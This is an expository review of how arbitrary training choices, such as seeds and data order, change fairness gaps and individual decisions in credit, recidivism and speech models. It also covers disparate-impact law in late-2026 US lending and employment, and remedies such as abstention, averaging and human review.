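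A developer cannot close every gap by choosing a different model that is equally accurate. If the information on the application form predicts repayment less well for group B, even the best predictor makes more mistakes about B. The developer could then equalise the error rates only by making the model worse for A, so collecting more useful information about B would be a better remedy. Underspecification concerns the part of a gap that can change while overall accuracy stays the same.

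Gaps are also harder to measure than averages. A test of 10,000 people includes about 1,000 from group B. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, the standard error of the measured rate is 0.3 percentage points for the whole test and 0.95 for group B.

### Early evidence from skin images, language and census data

This measurement problem affected the Google study's experiment with photographs of skin conditions. The team trained ten copies of the model, varying only the random starting weights in the last stage of training, and measured accuracy separately for each type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to sunlight. The copies' accuracy varied more on some skin types than it did overall, so an auditor would have judged some copies less fair than others.

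To check whether small group sizes explained this, the team ran another permutation test, shuffling the skin-type labels among the photographs. The shuffled groups varied at least as much as the real ones 54% of the time for type III, 42% for type V, 29% for type II and 3% for type IV. Only type IV varied more than sampling noise would usually produce. This is weak evidence, because at least one of four independent tests would give a result of 3% or lower by chance about 11% of the time. The team described the tests as exploratory, and the results are better treated as a reason to investigate than as a finding about skin type.

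The same study's evidence on gender was stronger. The team pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For many professions, they compared how similar each model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the percentage of women in each profession in the United States.

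The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, while their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. On a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the gender correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and accuracy from 96.0% to 96.5%. Test scores were only weakly related to the gender correlation on either task, so a model could be accurate without strong gender associations. Models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble each other, especially on pronouns. The correlation measures how closely a model's ratings follow employment statistics, not how large the differences are, so it doesn't show how much harm a user would suffer.

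In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the source of such variation. They trained small networks to predict from US census data whether people were high earners. For each sex, they calculated the true positive rate, which is the share of high earners the model identifies, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other people it mistakes for high earners. Their main measure of the gap averages the differences between the sexes in these two rates.

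Changing the order of the training examples made the gap between groups vary widely across 50 runs, even when all the runs started from the same weights. Changing only the starting weights made the gap vary much less. In runs that shared an order, the gaps rose and fell together during training, with an average correlation of about 0.94. Overall performance was much more stable than the gap.

A simplified calculation shows how order can matter this much. Suppose a model has a single number w and moves a fraction η of the way towards each example y that it meets:

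w ← w + η(y − w)

An example from k steps earlier then has a weight of η(1 − η)^k in the current value. With η = 0.1, the last ten examples have 65% of the total weight. If one person in ten belongs to group B, those ten examples include nobody from B 35% of the time and at least three people from B 7% of the time. A neural network is more complicated, but Ganesh and colleagues likewise found that the most recent updates strongly influenced the gap, regardless of the earlier ones. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable.

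*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* found that starting weights mattered most on tabular data, but it measured overall accuracy and disagreement about individual cases, not gaps between groups. The census networks also trained for 300 passes through the data, long after their accuracy had levelled off, so the influence of the starting weights may have faded by then.

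### Six copies of a speech recogniser

The most detailed recent evidence comes from speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy measured how much the seed changes the gaps between groups and compared this with the effect of a deliberate design decision in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (September 2026). They used Granite-Speech-2B, in which one network processes the sound, a second compresses the result into audio tokens, and a language model writes the transcript.

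The design decision was how much to compress the audio, and the researchers fine-tuned the model at five levels, from 168 audio tokens per ten seconds of speech down to 63. Stronger compression gives the language model less detail, and they expected this to reduce accuracy most for speakers on whom the model already performed poorly. At the standard level, they trained six copies with different seeds. All six started from the same released weights, so the seed affected only dropout and the order of the training examples.

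The training data were 460 hours of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The measure of accuracy was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The six copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings and by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The copy with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. For three copies of a model with four times as many parameters, the spreads were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

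The researchers measured group gaps with Fair-Speech, a dataset of recordings labelled with the speaker's ethnicity, gender, age and other characteristics. Black speakers had the highest word error rate at every level of compression, so their disadvantage was not an accident of one run. But its size depended on the run, as the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. A conventional study would have trained one copy of the model and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the test recordings. That method gave an interval only 1.76 points wide.

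The main measure of inequality was the normalised gap:

(highest group error rate − lowest group error rate) / overall error rate

To separate the two influences, the researchers took nine models, one for every combination of three seeds and three compression levels. They divided the total variation in the gap into a part that follows the seed averages, a part that follows the compression averages and a remainder. For ethnicity, the seed accounted for 85.3% and compression for 8.3%. Other groups and measures gave different results:

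| Gap | Share due to seed | Share due to compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalised gap | 85.3% | 8.3% |
| Accent, normalised gap | 91.0% | 1.1% |
| Ethnicity, highest rate ÷ lowest | 53.2% | 40.6% |
| First language, highest rate ÷ lowest | 59.1% | 15.4% |
| Socioeconomic status, highest rate ÷ lowest | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Gender, normalised gap | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Age, normalised gap | 4.9% | 90.8% |

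If all nine models had differed only by chance, the seed would have accounted for about a quarter of the variation on average, and half would have been left in the remainder. The seed's actual share was 85.3%, so models with the same seed had similar ethnicity gaps at all three compression levels. This fits the census experiment, where the gaps of runs with the same data order moved together. Switching dropout off also left 78% of the seed's effect on the ethnicity gap, measured as a standard deviation, so most of the effect probably comes from data order.

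Nine models is a small sample, though. Ginjala and colleagues report a p-value of 0.009 for the ethnicity result, obtained by shuffling the seed labels within each compression level. With nine models, this shuffling can produce only 36 distinct groupings, so a test on them alone could not give a p-value below 1/36, or about 0.03. The shares of variation can also change considerably with the set of runs. In a larger but less balanced set of 12 runs, the seed accounted for 52.5% of the variation in the gender gap instead of 9.4%.

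A copy that is less accurate for every group might have a larger gap for that reason alone. This was a minor factor in the ethnicity gap, where 81% of the variance between seeds remained after the researchers adjusted for overall accuracy. Only 4% remained for the accent gap when they measured it as the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest.

Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours weakened the effect of the seed. With 460 hours, the seed changed the results more than compression did on 23 of 30 combinations of group and measure. With 960 hours, it did so on only six, and for the normalised ethnicity gap the two effects were almost equal. The extra 500 hours consisted of more difficult recordings, which also made the data more varied. This variety may have mattered more than the amount of data, because going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings had increased the seed's effect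 by 37%.

The results suggest how much the gaps of two systems, each trained once, must differ before the difference is unlikely to be due to the random seed. If the gap has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2·σ and will exceed 1.96·√2·σ by chance only 5% of the time. For the ethnicity gap, σ was 0.108, so the threshold is 0.30. This figure is rough because it comes from six runs of one system.

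### Searching for a fairer model of equal accuracy

If a gap can change while accuracy stays the same, a developer can train several models and keep the one with the smallest gap. This idea fits the existing US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that applies the same rule to everyone can still be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without good reason. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of such a case. First, the plaintiff shows a disparity, such as a lower approval rate for women. The company then argues that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff can still win by presenting an alternative that would serve the need equally well with less disparity. When the alternative is another model, scholars call it a less discriminatory algorithm.

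How much a search can achieve depends on whether it aims at fairness. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared deliberate search with random choice among nearly equally accurate models. They treat a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about the people in a dataset. If a person has a probability p of repaying, the most accurate decision is to approve when p is above 0.5. Reversing that decision lowers the expected number of correct decisions by

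|2p − 1|

which is small for people near the cutoff. Someone with a 45% chance of repaying costs only 0.1 of a correct decision to approve.

In an example with 1,000 loan applicants, 700 are in group A and 300 are in group B. The most accurate model approves 80% of A and 70% of B. Approving 30 more people from B closes the gap. If each has a 45% chance of repaying, this results in three fewer correct decisions on average, which lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points. Dai and colleagues study a method based on reversing the decisions in each group that reduce accuracy the least. They prove that it finds the smallest possible gap in approval rates for a given loss of accuracy.

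They tried this on three standard datasets. Eliminating the gap in favourable predictions lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on German Credit, which has 1,000 records, and on a much larger set of health records. On Adult, a dataset about income, it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points.

Random choice did worse. With a tolerance of two points of accuracy on German Credit, the fairest of 40 randomly drawn models would have a gap about 46% smaller than the most accurate model's. On the health data, drawing at random from all possible lists of decisions barely reduced the gap, though drawing from logistic regressions worked better. Dai and colleagues also prove that in a large dataset, nearly all the models within a small tolerance lose as much accuracy as the tolerance allows. A developer who picks one of these models at random will therefore usually lose the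 full two points and may gain little fairness.

The deliberate search uses group membership, which a real lender may be unable to do. In the example, it approves people from B with a 45% chance of repaying but still rejects people from A with the same chance. This in effect sets a separate cutoff for each group, and legal scholars disagree about how far the law permits such use of group membership. The results are best read as an upper limit on what a model without access to group membership could achieve.

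### What a search can find and a court can verify

Laufer and colleagues tested a more ordinary search, which never gives the model the person's group. They retrained standard models with new seeds or on new random samples of the training data. On a separate evaluation set, they picked the model with the smallest gap between groups in selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction. They then measured that model's gap again on fresh test data.

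On the Adult dataset, choosing from 100 models reduced the gap by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1.7 for logistic regression, compared with the average model in the search. For random forests, changing only the random seed reduced it by 0.6 points. The chosen forest also performed slightly better by the researchers' measure, while the chosen logistic regression model performed slightly worse.

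On German Credit, none of the searches reduced the gap by a statistically significant amount. The dataset is small and the gap was already narrow. Dai and colleagues report a 46% reduction on the same dataset, but they chose and measured their models on the same 1,000 records, so some of that reduction might disappear on new applicants.

Even a successful search often misses the fairest model. Among random forests trained on the Adult dataset with different random seeds, the model with the smallest gap on the evaluation data also had the smallest gap on the test data only about 30% of the time. A company that searches in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves fairer than the one it chose. Laufer and colleagues conclude that punishing companies for this may be unwise.

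Courts face a related difficulty because they have no held-out data. By the time of a trial, the plaintiff may have seen both the company's development data and the later applicants. Suppose the plaintiff proposes a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the old data, rejects everyone who did not, and approves all the new applicants. This rule has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap between groups among the new applicants, but it is useless for future lending. A flexible neural network can do something similar less obviously.

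Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its reasonably projected performance. A court would have to judge whether, on people neither side has seen, the alternative is likely to be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap between groups. They suggest that the court also consider how complex the two models are. But if two models looked identical during development and only later data show that one is fairer, the company had no way to choose correctly. Switching to the fairer model would still help future applicants.

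Companies might also argue that a gap is mathematically unavoidable, which is true for a perfect model when groups differ in their outcomes. Suppose 80% of one group of 500 applicants would repay, and 60% of another group of 500. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so its approval rates differ by 20 points. Equalising the rates requires at least 100 wrong decisions, which limits accuracy to 90%. A lender whose model is less than 90% accurate cannot defend its gap this way, because some set of decisions would have 90% accuracy and no gap. The lender may still be unable to find a usable model that makes those decisions, since the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay.

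The example also shows that closing one gap can open another. If the lender equalises approval rates by rejecting 100 people from the first group who would have repaid, the error rate is 20% in that group and zero in the other. If it instead rejects 50 such people and approves 50 from the second group who would default, both groups have an error rate of 10%, but all the wrongly rejected people belong to the first group.

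Finding the fairest possible model can also be extremely slow. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof shows that it includes the subset sum problem, which is to find numbers in a list that add up to an exact target. The fast exact method of Dai and colleagues is consistent with this result because it applies to models that can decide separately for each person. Reversing one of those decisions changes the gap by one of only two amounts in each direction, depending on the person's group. Laufer and colleagues consider models that cannot see the group and so must give the same answer to everyone with the same features. Changing that answer can affect both groups by many different amounts.

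The hardness result is also a weak defence for a company. Laufer and colleagues show that, given full information about the population, an efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires an alternative to be significantly better, a company that has come very close to that minimum faces little legal risk.

### US disparate-impact law in late 2026

Federal agencies have stopped much of their disparate-impact enforcement since 2025, though the main statutes remain in force. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B*, from the consumer-law organisation NCLC, describes how Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to remove the doctrine from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

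For lending, the main change is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* describes the amendments as clarifying obligations under the statute. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the rule states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, and most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the changes.

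The bureau argues that the act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination statutes, and that earlier regulators relied only on its legislative history. Critics reply that Congress, courts and regulators had accepted the doctrine for 50 years. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. A civil rights group has since filed the second lawsuit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

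Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this act covers disparate impact, with safeguards against abusive claims (Nixon Peabody, *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued its own rules on such claims in 2013 and proposed removing them in January 2026 (HUD, 2026). Removing these rules would not overturn the court's decision. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the lending rule is therefore likely to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car finance.

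In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency cannot abolish it, but the Justice Department now reads it narrowly. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports a June opinion that liability should cover only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Plaintiffs would still have to present an equally effective alternative, but employers could justify a practice merely by showing that it is rational or helpful for a valid purpose. By October, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

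Similar changes affect organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for them in December 2025, and the Education Department did the same in July 2026. The health department has also issued a final rule, which KFF examines in *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

State law therefore matters more now. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* reports that California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may therefore still need to compare models for disparate impact, although the federal credit regulator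 no longer requires this.

### Should companies have to search?

Black and colleagues, as summarised by Dai and colleagues, propose that companies should have to look for less discriminatory models before deployment. Companies typically defend a disparity as necessary for accuracy, but that defence fails if an equally accurate model has a smaller gap. Companies are also in the best position to search, because they have the data and can retrain the model, while a rejected applicant may struggle to get access to either.

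Lenders with limited resources can still run a basic search. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, recommend that such lenders start by comparing different families of models, such as logistic regression and tree-based models, instead of fine-tuning the settings of one. Most of the researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination. They also report that an earlier method of theirs, which changes the training process, reduced racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without losing accuracy.

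The main legal objection is that liability for unequal outcomes pushes companies to make decisions based on race. The Justice Department makes this argument about employers in its opinion. The Federal Trade Commission gave a similar reason when it abandoned disparate-impact cases in August 2026, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The objection is stronger against separate cutoffs for each group than against the search by Laufer and colleagues, in which every candidate model ignores group membership and the company uses group membership only to compare finished models. Someone who thinks race should play no part even in choosing between models will object to both.

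A duty to search for fairer models would also require deciding which gap to reduce, since equal approval rates may come with unequal error rates. A lender with only a thousand past customers may find that no candidate model is reliably fairer than the others, as in the German Credit experiment.

These practical objections are stronger against holding a company liable for a better model that someone finds later than against requiring it to compare candidate models beforehand. The experiments support a limited duty to train a reasonable range of models, measure their gaps on held-out data, and record the reasons for the choice. They do not support assuming that a much fairer model always exists. Retraining with new seeds brought only small improvements, and the large ones came from methods that use group membership.

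### Choosing the model that passes the audit

A company can use the same freedom to look fair. Suppose it trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 5 percentage points, and its audit measures each gap with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 1.3 points on average. The company can report this figure truthfully, but its customers will still experience a gap of 5 points. Measuring the chosen model again on fresh data would reveal the difference. Laufer and colleagues cite Black and others, who call this kind of manipulation "D-hacking".

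In other cases, the selected model really is fairer on the audit population. The best of six speech recognisers would typically have a normalised ethnicity gap about 0.14 below the average, and the recordings vary too little to explain all of that difference. But given the Common Voice results, the advantage may not carry over to other speakers.

Ganesh and colleagues describe a more direct form of manipulation. By choosing the order of the examples in a single final pass through the data, they could raise or lower the gap between groups with little effect on overall accuracy. This can make a model fairer with little compute, and it was competitive with established methods. An adversary could also use it to widen the gap, even when the training includes a method meant to reduce it. A company could use one such pass to shrink the gap for an audit and another to restore it, without changing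 the data or the architecture. An auditor would therefore need to check the exact weights in use, and check them again whenever the company retrains.

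## Fairness to individuals: decisions that depend on an arbitrary choice of model

Two lenders can use models that are equally accurate, both overall and within every group, and still make opposite decisions about the same applicant. The applicant might complain that the rejection depended on which model the lender happened to train. To judge that complaint, it helps to know how many applicants get conflicting decisions from equally accurate models, and how evenly those models split between approving and rejecting each applicant.

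### Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency

Suppose a lender has picked a baseline model f₀ from the near-optimal set. Marx, Calmon and Ustun proposed two measures in 2020. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one other near-optimal model would reverse:

ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max_f 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Here n is the number of people, f ranges over the near-optimal set, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if the lender replaced the baseline with one other model:

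discrepancy = max_f (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f₀(xᵢ)]

Discrepancy is never larger than ambiguity, because it counts only the changes produced by a single rival model, while ambiguity can use a different rival for each person. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) extends both measures to risk scores by counting a conflict when a person's score changes by at least a chosen amount.

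Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, use a measure that needs no baseline. Self-consistency is the probability that two models from the same training process, each trained on a different sample of data, give a person the same decision. If B₀ of B models reject the person and B₁ approve, the estimate is

1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and close to 0.5 when many models split evenly. It does not depend on whether the predictions are correct, so the models can all agree about someone and all be wrong.

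Suppose three models each decide on ten applicants and are each right about eight of them, but their mistakes fall on different people:

| Applicants | Model A | Model B | Model C | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
| 3–4 | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |
| 5–6 | right | right | wrong | 1/3 |
| 7–10 | right | right | right | 1 |

With model A as the baseline, ambiguity is 60%, because at least one of B and C would reverse the decision for each of applicants 1 to 6. Discrepancy is 40%, because switching to B changes the decisions for applicants 1 to 4, and switching to C changes them for applicants 1, 2, 5 and 6. Average self-consistency is (6 × 1/3 + 4 × 1)/10, or 60%.

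If we add two more models, one wrong about applicants 7 and 8 and the other about 9 and 10, ambiguity rises to 100%, but discrepancy stays at 40% and average self-consistency at 60%. Ambiguity can only grow as researchers find more models, so the figure means little unless they also report how thoroughly they searched. The models' error rates limit discrepancy. Two models can disagree on a yes-or-no question only if one is wrong, so two models with 20% error can disagree about at most 40% of people.

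### Measurements on defendants and prisoners

Marx, Calmon and Ustun calculated ambiguity and discrepancy exactly for linear models that predict reoffending. They found that models of similar accuracy could make severely conflicting predictions, and argued that developers should measure and report these conflicts.

Cooper and colleagues trained 101 random forests on the COMPAS data on defendants, each on a different random resample of the training set. About half of the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning more than 18% of the forests made the minority prediction. For nearly a quarter, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the forests were almost evenly split.

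The researchers trained each forest on a different sample and kept the less accurate ones, so these figures reflect more than the choice among near-optimal models. They show how much decisions might have changed if the developer had collected different data. The disagreement could be smaller if the researchers had used one fixed dataset and kept only the most accurate forests.

A study of prisons in Catalonia, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), found much less disagreement. Staff there have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to sort inmates into low, medium and high risk, and these ratings inform decisions about parole and prison conditions. Singh and Castillo assembled data on more than 17,500 releases and looked for better models among scoring systems that multiply each of 43 features by a whole number and add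 the results. No multiplier could be negative, so an inmate's progress in rehabilitation could never raise the score.

The search first looked for the most accurate scoring system, giving equal weight to errors about people who reoffended and people who did not. It then looked among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest gaps in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. With a tolerance of one percentage point and ten random seeds, the search produced 78 models.

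Singh and Castillo tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models drawn at random from the 78 gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people. Two random models would disagree about roughly three in ten of the remaining people, most of whom had scores near the cutoff. The models' multipliers varied widely, so two models could make the same prediction for different reasons.

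Singh and Castillo also proved how severe disagreement can be in the worst case. Take K models with an average error rate of L, so that on average μ = KL of them are wrong about a given person. If r models are wrong about someone, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. The total is greatest when the mistakes are spread as evenly as possible, which means that average self-consistency is at least

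1 − [μ(K − μ) − δ(1 − δ)] / (K(K − 1)/2)

where δ is the fractional part of μ. For the three models in the example, μ and δ are both 0.6 and the bound is 60%, exactly the value found above. For 78 models that are right 65% of the time, about the accuracy of the models from the first step, it would be 54%. The observed 91% is much higher because the Catalan models mostly made their mistakes about the same people. High agreement is therefore not a sign of high accuracy.

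The search found 78 models, but other near-optimal models it did not find might reverse further decisions. The requirements on multipliers and group gaps also ruled out many models that a search based on accuracy alone would have kept.

### Whether some groups face more instability

The evidence is mixed on whether this arbitrariness affects some groups more than others. On the Adult income data, Cooper and colleagues found less consistent predictions for men than for women. The distance between the two groups' distributions of self-consistency was 0.127, compared with 0.007 between racial groups in the COMPAS data. But they rarely found such differences across the datasets they tried, and Singh and Castillo report that the high agreement they found also held within subgroups.

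Other researchers found the opposite. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) reports that Watson-Daniels and others found that conflicting risk estimates disproportionately affect people from minority groups. In their census experiment, Ganesh and colleagues also found that predictions were least stable for under-represented groups. Both patterns make sense if instability depends on how many members of a group are near the cutoff and how many similar people are in the training data. Neither factor always disadvantages the same group, so a developer has to measure self-consistency separately for each group.

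### Is an arbitrary decision unfair?

Haghighat and colleagues recount that Black, Raghavan and Barocas wrote of a "crisis of justifiability". A lender usually justifies a rejection by pointing to its model's accuracy. If an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, that justification supports approval as much as rejection, so it doesn't explain why this applicant was turned down.

One reply is that borderline cases are uncertain under any method. Two experienced loan officers may also disagree, and any cutoff separates people who are nearly alike. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) gives an example in which retraining a credit model produces overlapping ranges of scores for two people. Some of the models distinguish between the two people and others do not, and there is no true credit score to show which models are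 correct.

The reply works for many of the people in the Catalan study, whose scores were close to the cutoff. But an unstable prediction is different from an uncertain outcome. If an applicant has a 45% chance of repaying and the models estimate this well, they will all reject the applicant, although the outcome is very uncertain. Conversely, models may disagree about an applicant who is almost certain to repay but has an unusual history, because the training data include few similar people. The second applicant has a stronger complaint, because the lender could have collected the information that would have settled the question.

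The existence of a model that would reverse a decision is not enough to show that the decision is unfair. In the example with five models, at least one would reverse the decision for each of the ten applicants, and no choice of model would remove every complaint. The share of good models that would reverse the decision is a better guide. Two of the original three models would reverse the baseline's decision for applicants 1 and 2, but only one would do so for applicants 3 to 6.

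The philosophers Creel and Hellman consider a model arbitrary only if it fails to serve the decision-maker's purposes, according to *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which adopts their definition. A near-optimal model does serve those purposes, so it is not arbitrary in this sense. Creel and Hellman object instead to a system that shuts the same person out of many important opportunities without good reason.

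Cooper, Frankle and De Sa criticise this account for treating algorithms as reproducible, when rerunning the same training code may produce a different model. The correction is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument that repeated exclusion does more harm than a single unlucky rejection.

Suppose half of all good models would reject a certain applicant, who applies to ten lenders. If all ten use the same model, the applicant has a 50% chance of ten rejections. If each lender independently trains its own, that chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The average number of rejections is five in both cases, but with separate models the applicant almost certainly gets a loan. Creel and Hellman therefore suggest that decision-makers choose a model at random from the near-optimal set, though this helps only people whom some good models would accept.

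### Abstaining, averaging and reconciling

A developer can also withhold an automatic decision when the models disagree. Cooper and colleagues do this when self-consistency is below a threshold. A threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree. On the Adult data, the error rate with this rule was 8% among people who received a prediction, compared with 17% for a single random forest. The error rate among those who did not receive one was close to 40%, so much of the improvement came from leaving out hard cases.

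Abstaining would leave almost half the people in the COMPAS data without a decision. A stricter rule would be to abstain whenever any near-optimal model disagrees with the baseline. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that the abstention rate would then equal ambiguity, which is 60% in the three-model example. Some groups can also face more abstentions than others, as men did in the Adult data.

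Averaging gives everyone a decision. In the three-model example, a majority vote is right about all ten applicants because no two models make the same mistake. As with ensembles of reward models, voting cannot remove mistakes that the models share. It also stabilises some decisions much more than others. If 60% of all possible models would approve an applicant, a majority of 101 randomly drawn models will approve about 98% of the time. If only 51% would, the majority will approve about 58% of the time, so a second set of 101 models could easily reverse the first set's decision. Voting requires running many models, and Singh and Castillo note that it makes decisions harder to interpret.

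Cooper and colleagues combine the two approaches by replacing each model with a group of models that votes, and abstaining if the groups disagree. This leaves fewer people without a decision than abstention alone, but on the Adult data the error rate among those who received one was 14% instead of 8%.

Reconciliation uses outcomes to resolve disagreements between models. Suppose one model gives a set of 200 applicants an average repayment probability of 70% and another gives them 40%. If 45% of similar past applicants repaid, the first model's predictions for this set are probably too high, and the developer can lower them. Haghighat and colleagues start with the pairs of models that disagree most and use held-out labels to decide which model in each pair to correct. They shift that model's predictions partly towards the labels and partly towards agreement.

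They combine this with two other steps. The first adjusts a model's prediction for a person if its errors on similar people mostly go in one direction. The second changes a case's recorded label when the good models confidently predict the opposite. In their experiments, pairwise reconciliation often reduced disagreement to nearly zero while accuracy remained competitive.

Reconciling the models requires enough labelled examples of the kind they disagree about, and these may be scarce for applicants with unusual histories. Correcting the average prediction for a group also doesn't show which of its members will repay. Changing labels is risky too, because someone who repaid when all the models predicted default could be relabelled as a defaulter in the training data. The models might then agree because the data no longer contains the evidence that they were wrong.

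### The lowest score and human review

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns. They base this on the legal principle of deciding in the defendant's favour when in doubt. The table compares this policy with RisCanvi and with the average model from the first step of their search.

| Model or policy | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
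|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
| Average model from the first step | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest score in the pool | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

About 29% of the 1,881 people reoffended. Compared with the first-step models, the policy would wrongly flag about 200 fewer people and miss about 77 more reoffenders. Singh and Castillo acknowledge this harm to public safety, but argue that the institution should bear the consequences of doubt when a decision is punitive.

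The policy also did better than averaging or random choice when they gave equal weight to accuracy on reoffenders and non-reoffenders. This advantage may not hold in other settings. As they explain, most people do not reoffend, but the training data for 2015 to 2018 included only people who had reoffended, because five years had not yet passed for the others. Models trained on such data will tend to overestimate risk, so lowering the scores helps. Raising the cutoff of a single model might have had a similar effect. The policy also becomes more lenient as the pool grows, because adding a model can lower a person's minimum score but never raise it.

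Another option is to send unstable cases to a person. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (September 2026) tests a way to select them. For a yes-or-no question, the paper scores each case by

|average prediction − 1/2| − average change under small disturbances

where the second term measures how much the models' predictions move when the input changes slightly. If the models give an average probability of 0.8 and small disturbances move their predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.25. Cases below a chosen threshold go to a reviewer.

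The paper distinguishes audit risk, which arises when a wrong prediction goes unreviewed, from audit cost, which arises when a reviewer has to check a correct one. In one experiment, fine-tuned copies of BERT judged whether two sentences mean the same thing. With a single copy, about 40% of the wrong predictions went unreviewed. The share fell to about 25% with three copies and about 15% with 100, and ten copies were enough for most of that further drop.

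Reviewing cases on this scale takes a lot of work. The researchers let the share of cases under review exceed the models' error rate by up to 15 percentage points, so nearly a third of all cases in this task could go to review. They also assume that reviewers are always right, but Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both laypeople and experts tend to overestimate recidivism risk. If the models confidently agree on a wrong answer, the case will probably never reach a reviewer.

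### Scarce places and lotteries

These responses mostly assume that approving one person doesn't require rejecting another. A hospital programme with 100 places can't admit every borderline patient, and sending those patients to a reviewer doesn't create more places. A patient can also lose a place because someone else's score rises, even if their own score stays the same.

Jain and colleagues call the existence of many equally good selections "allocation multiplicity". Suppose ten people compete for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. The number of selections with the same result is

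C(6,4) × C(4,1) = 15 × 4 = 60

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b people from a. Two near-optimal models would reach at most two of these 60 selections.

Jain and colleagues tested how many different selections good models make in practice by simulating a healthcare programme with a semi-synthetic version of a hospital's records. In each simulation, 1,000 patients competed for places, and patients counted as qualified if they would have at least a given number of chronic illnesses the following year. The researchers generated near-optimal models in four ways, such as resampling the training data or changing the features. Any two models treated a given patient the same way about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn at random from all those with equal results. In one setting, 32% of patients were qualified and there were places for 25%. Between 10% and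 30% of the qualified patients in that setting received no place from any model, depending on the method used to generate the models.

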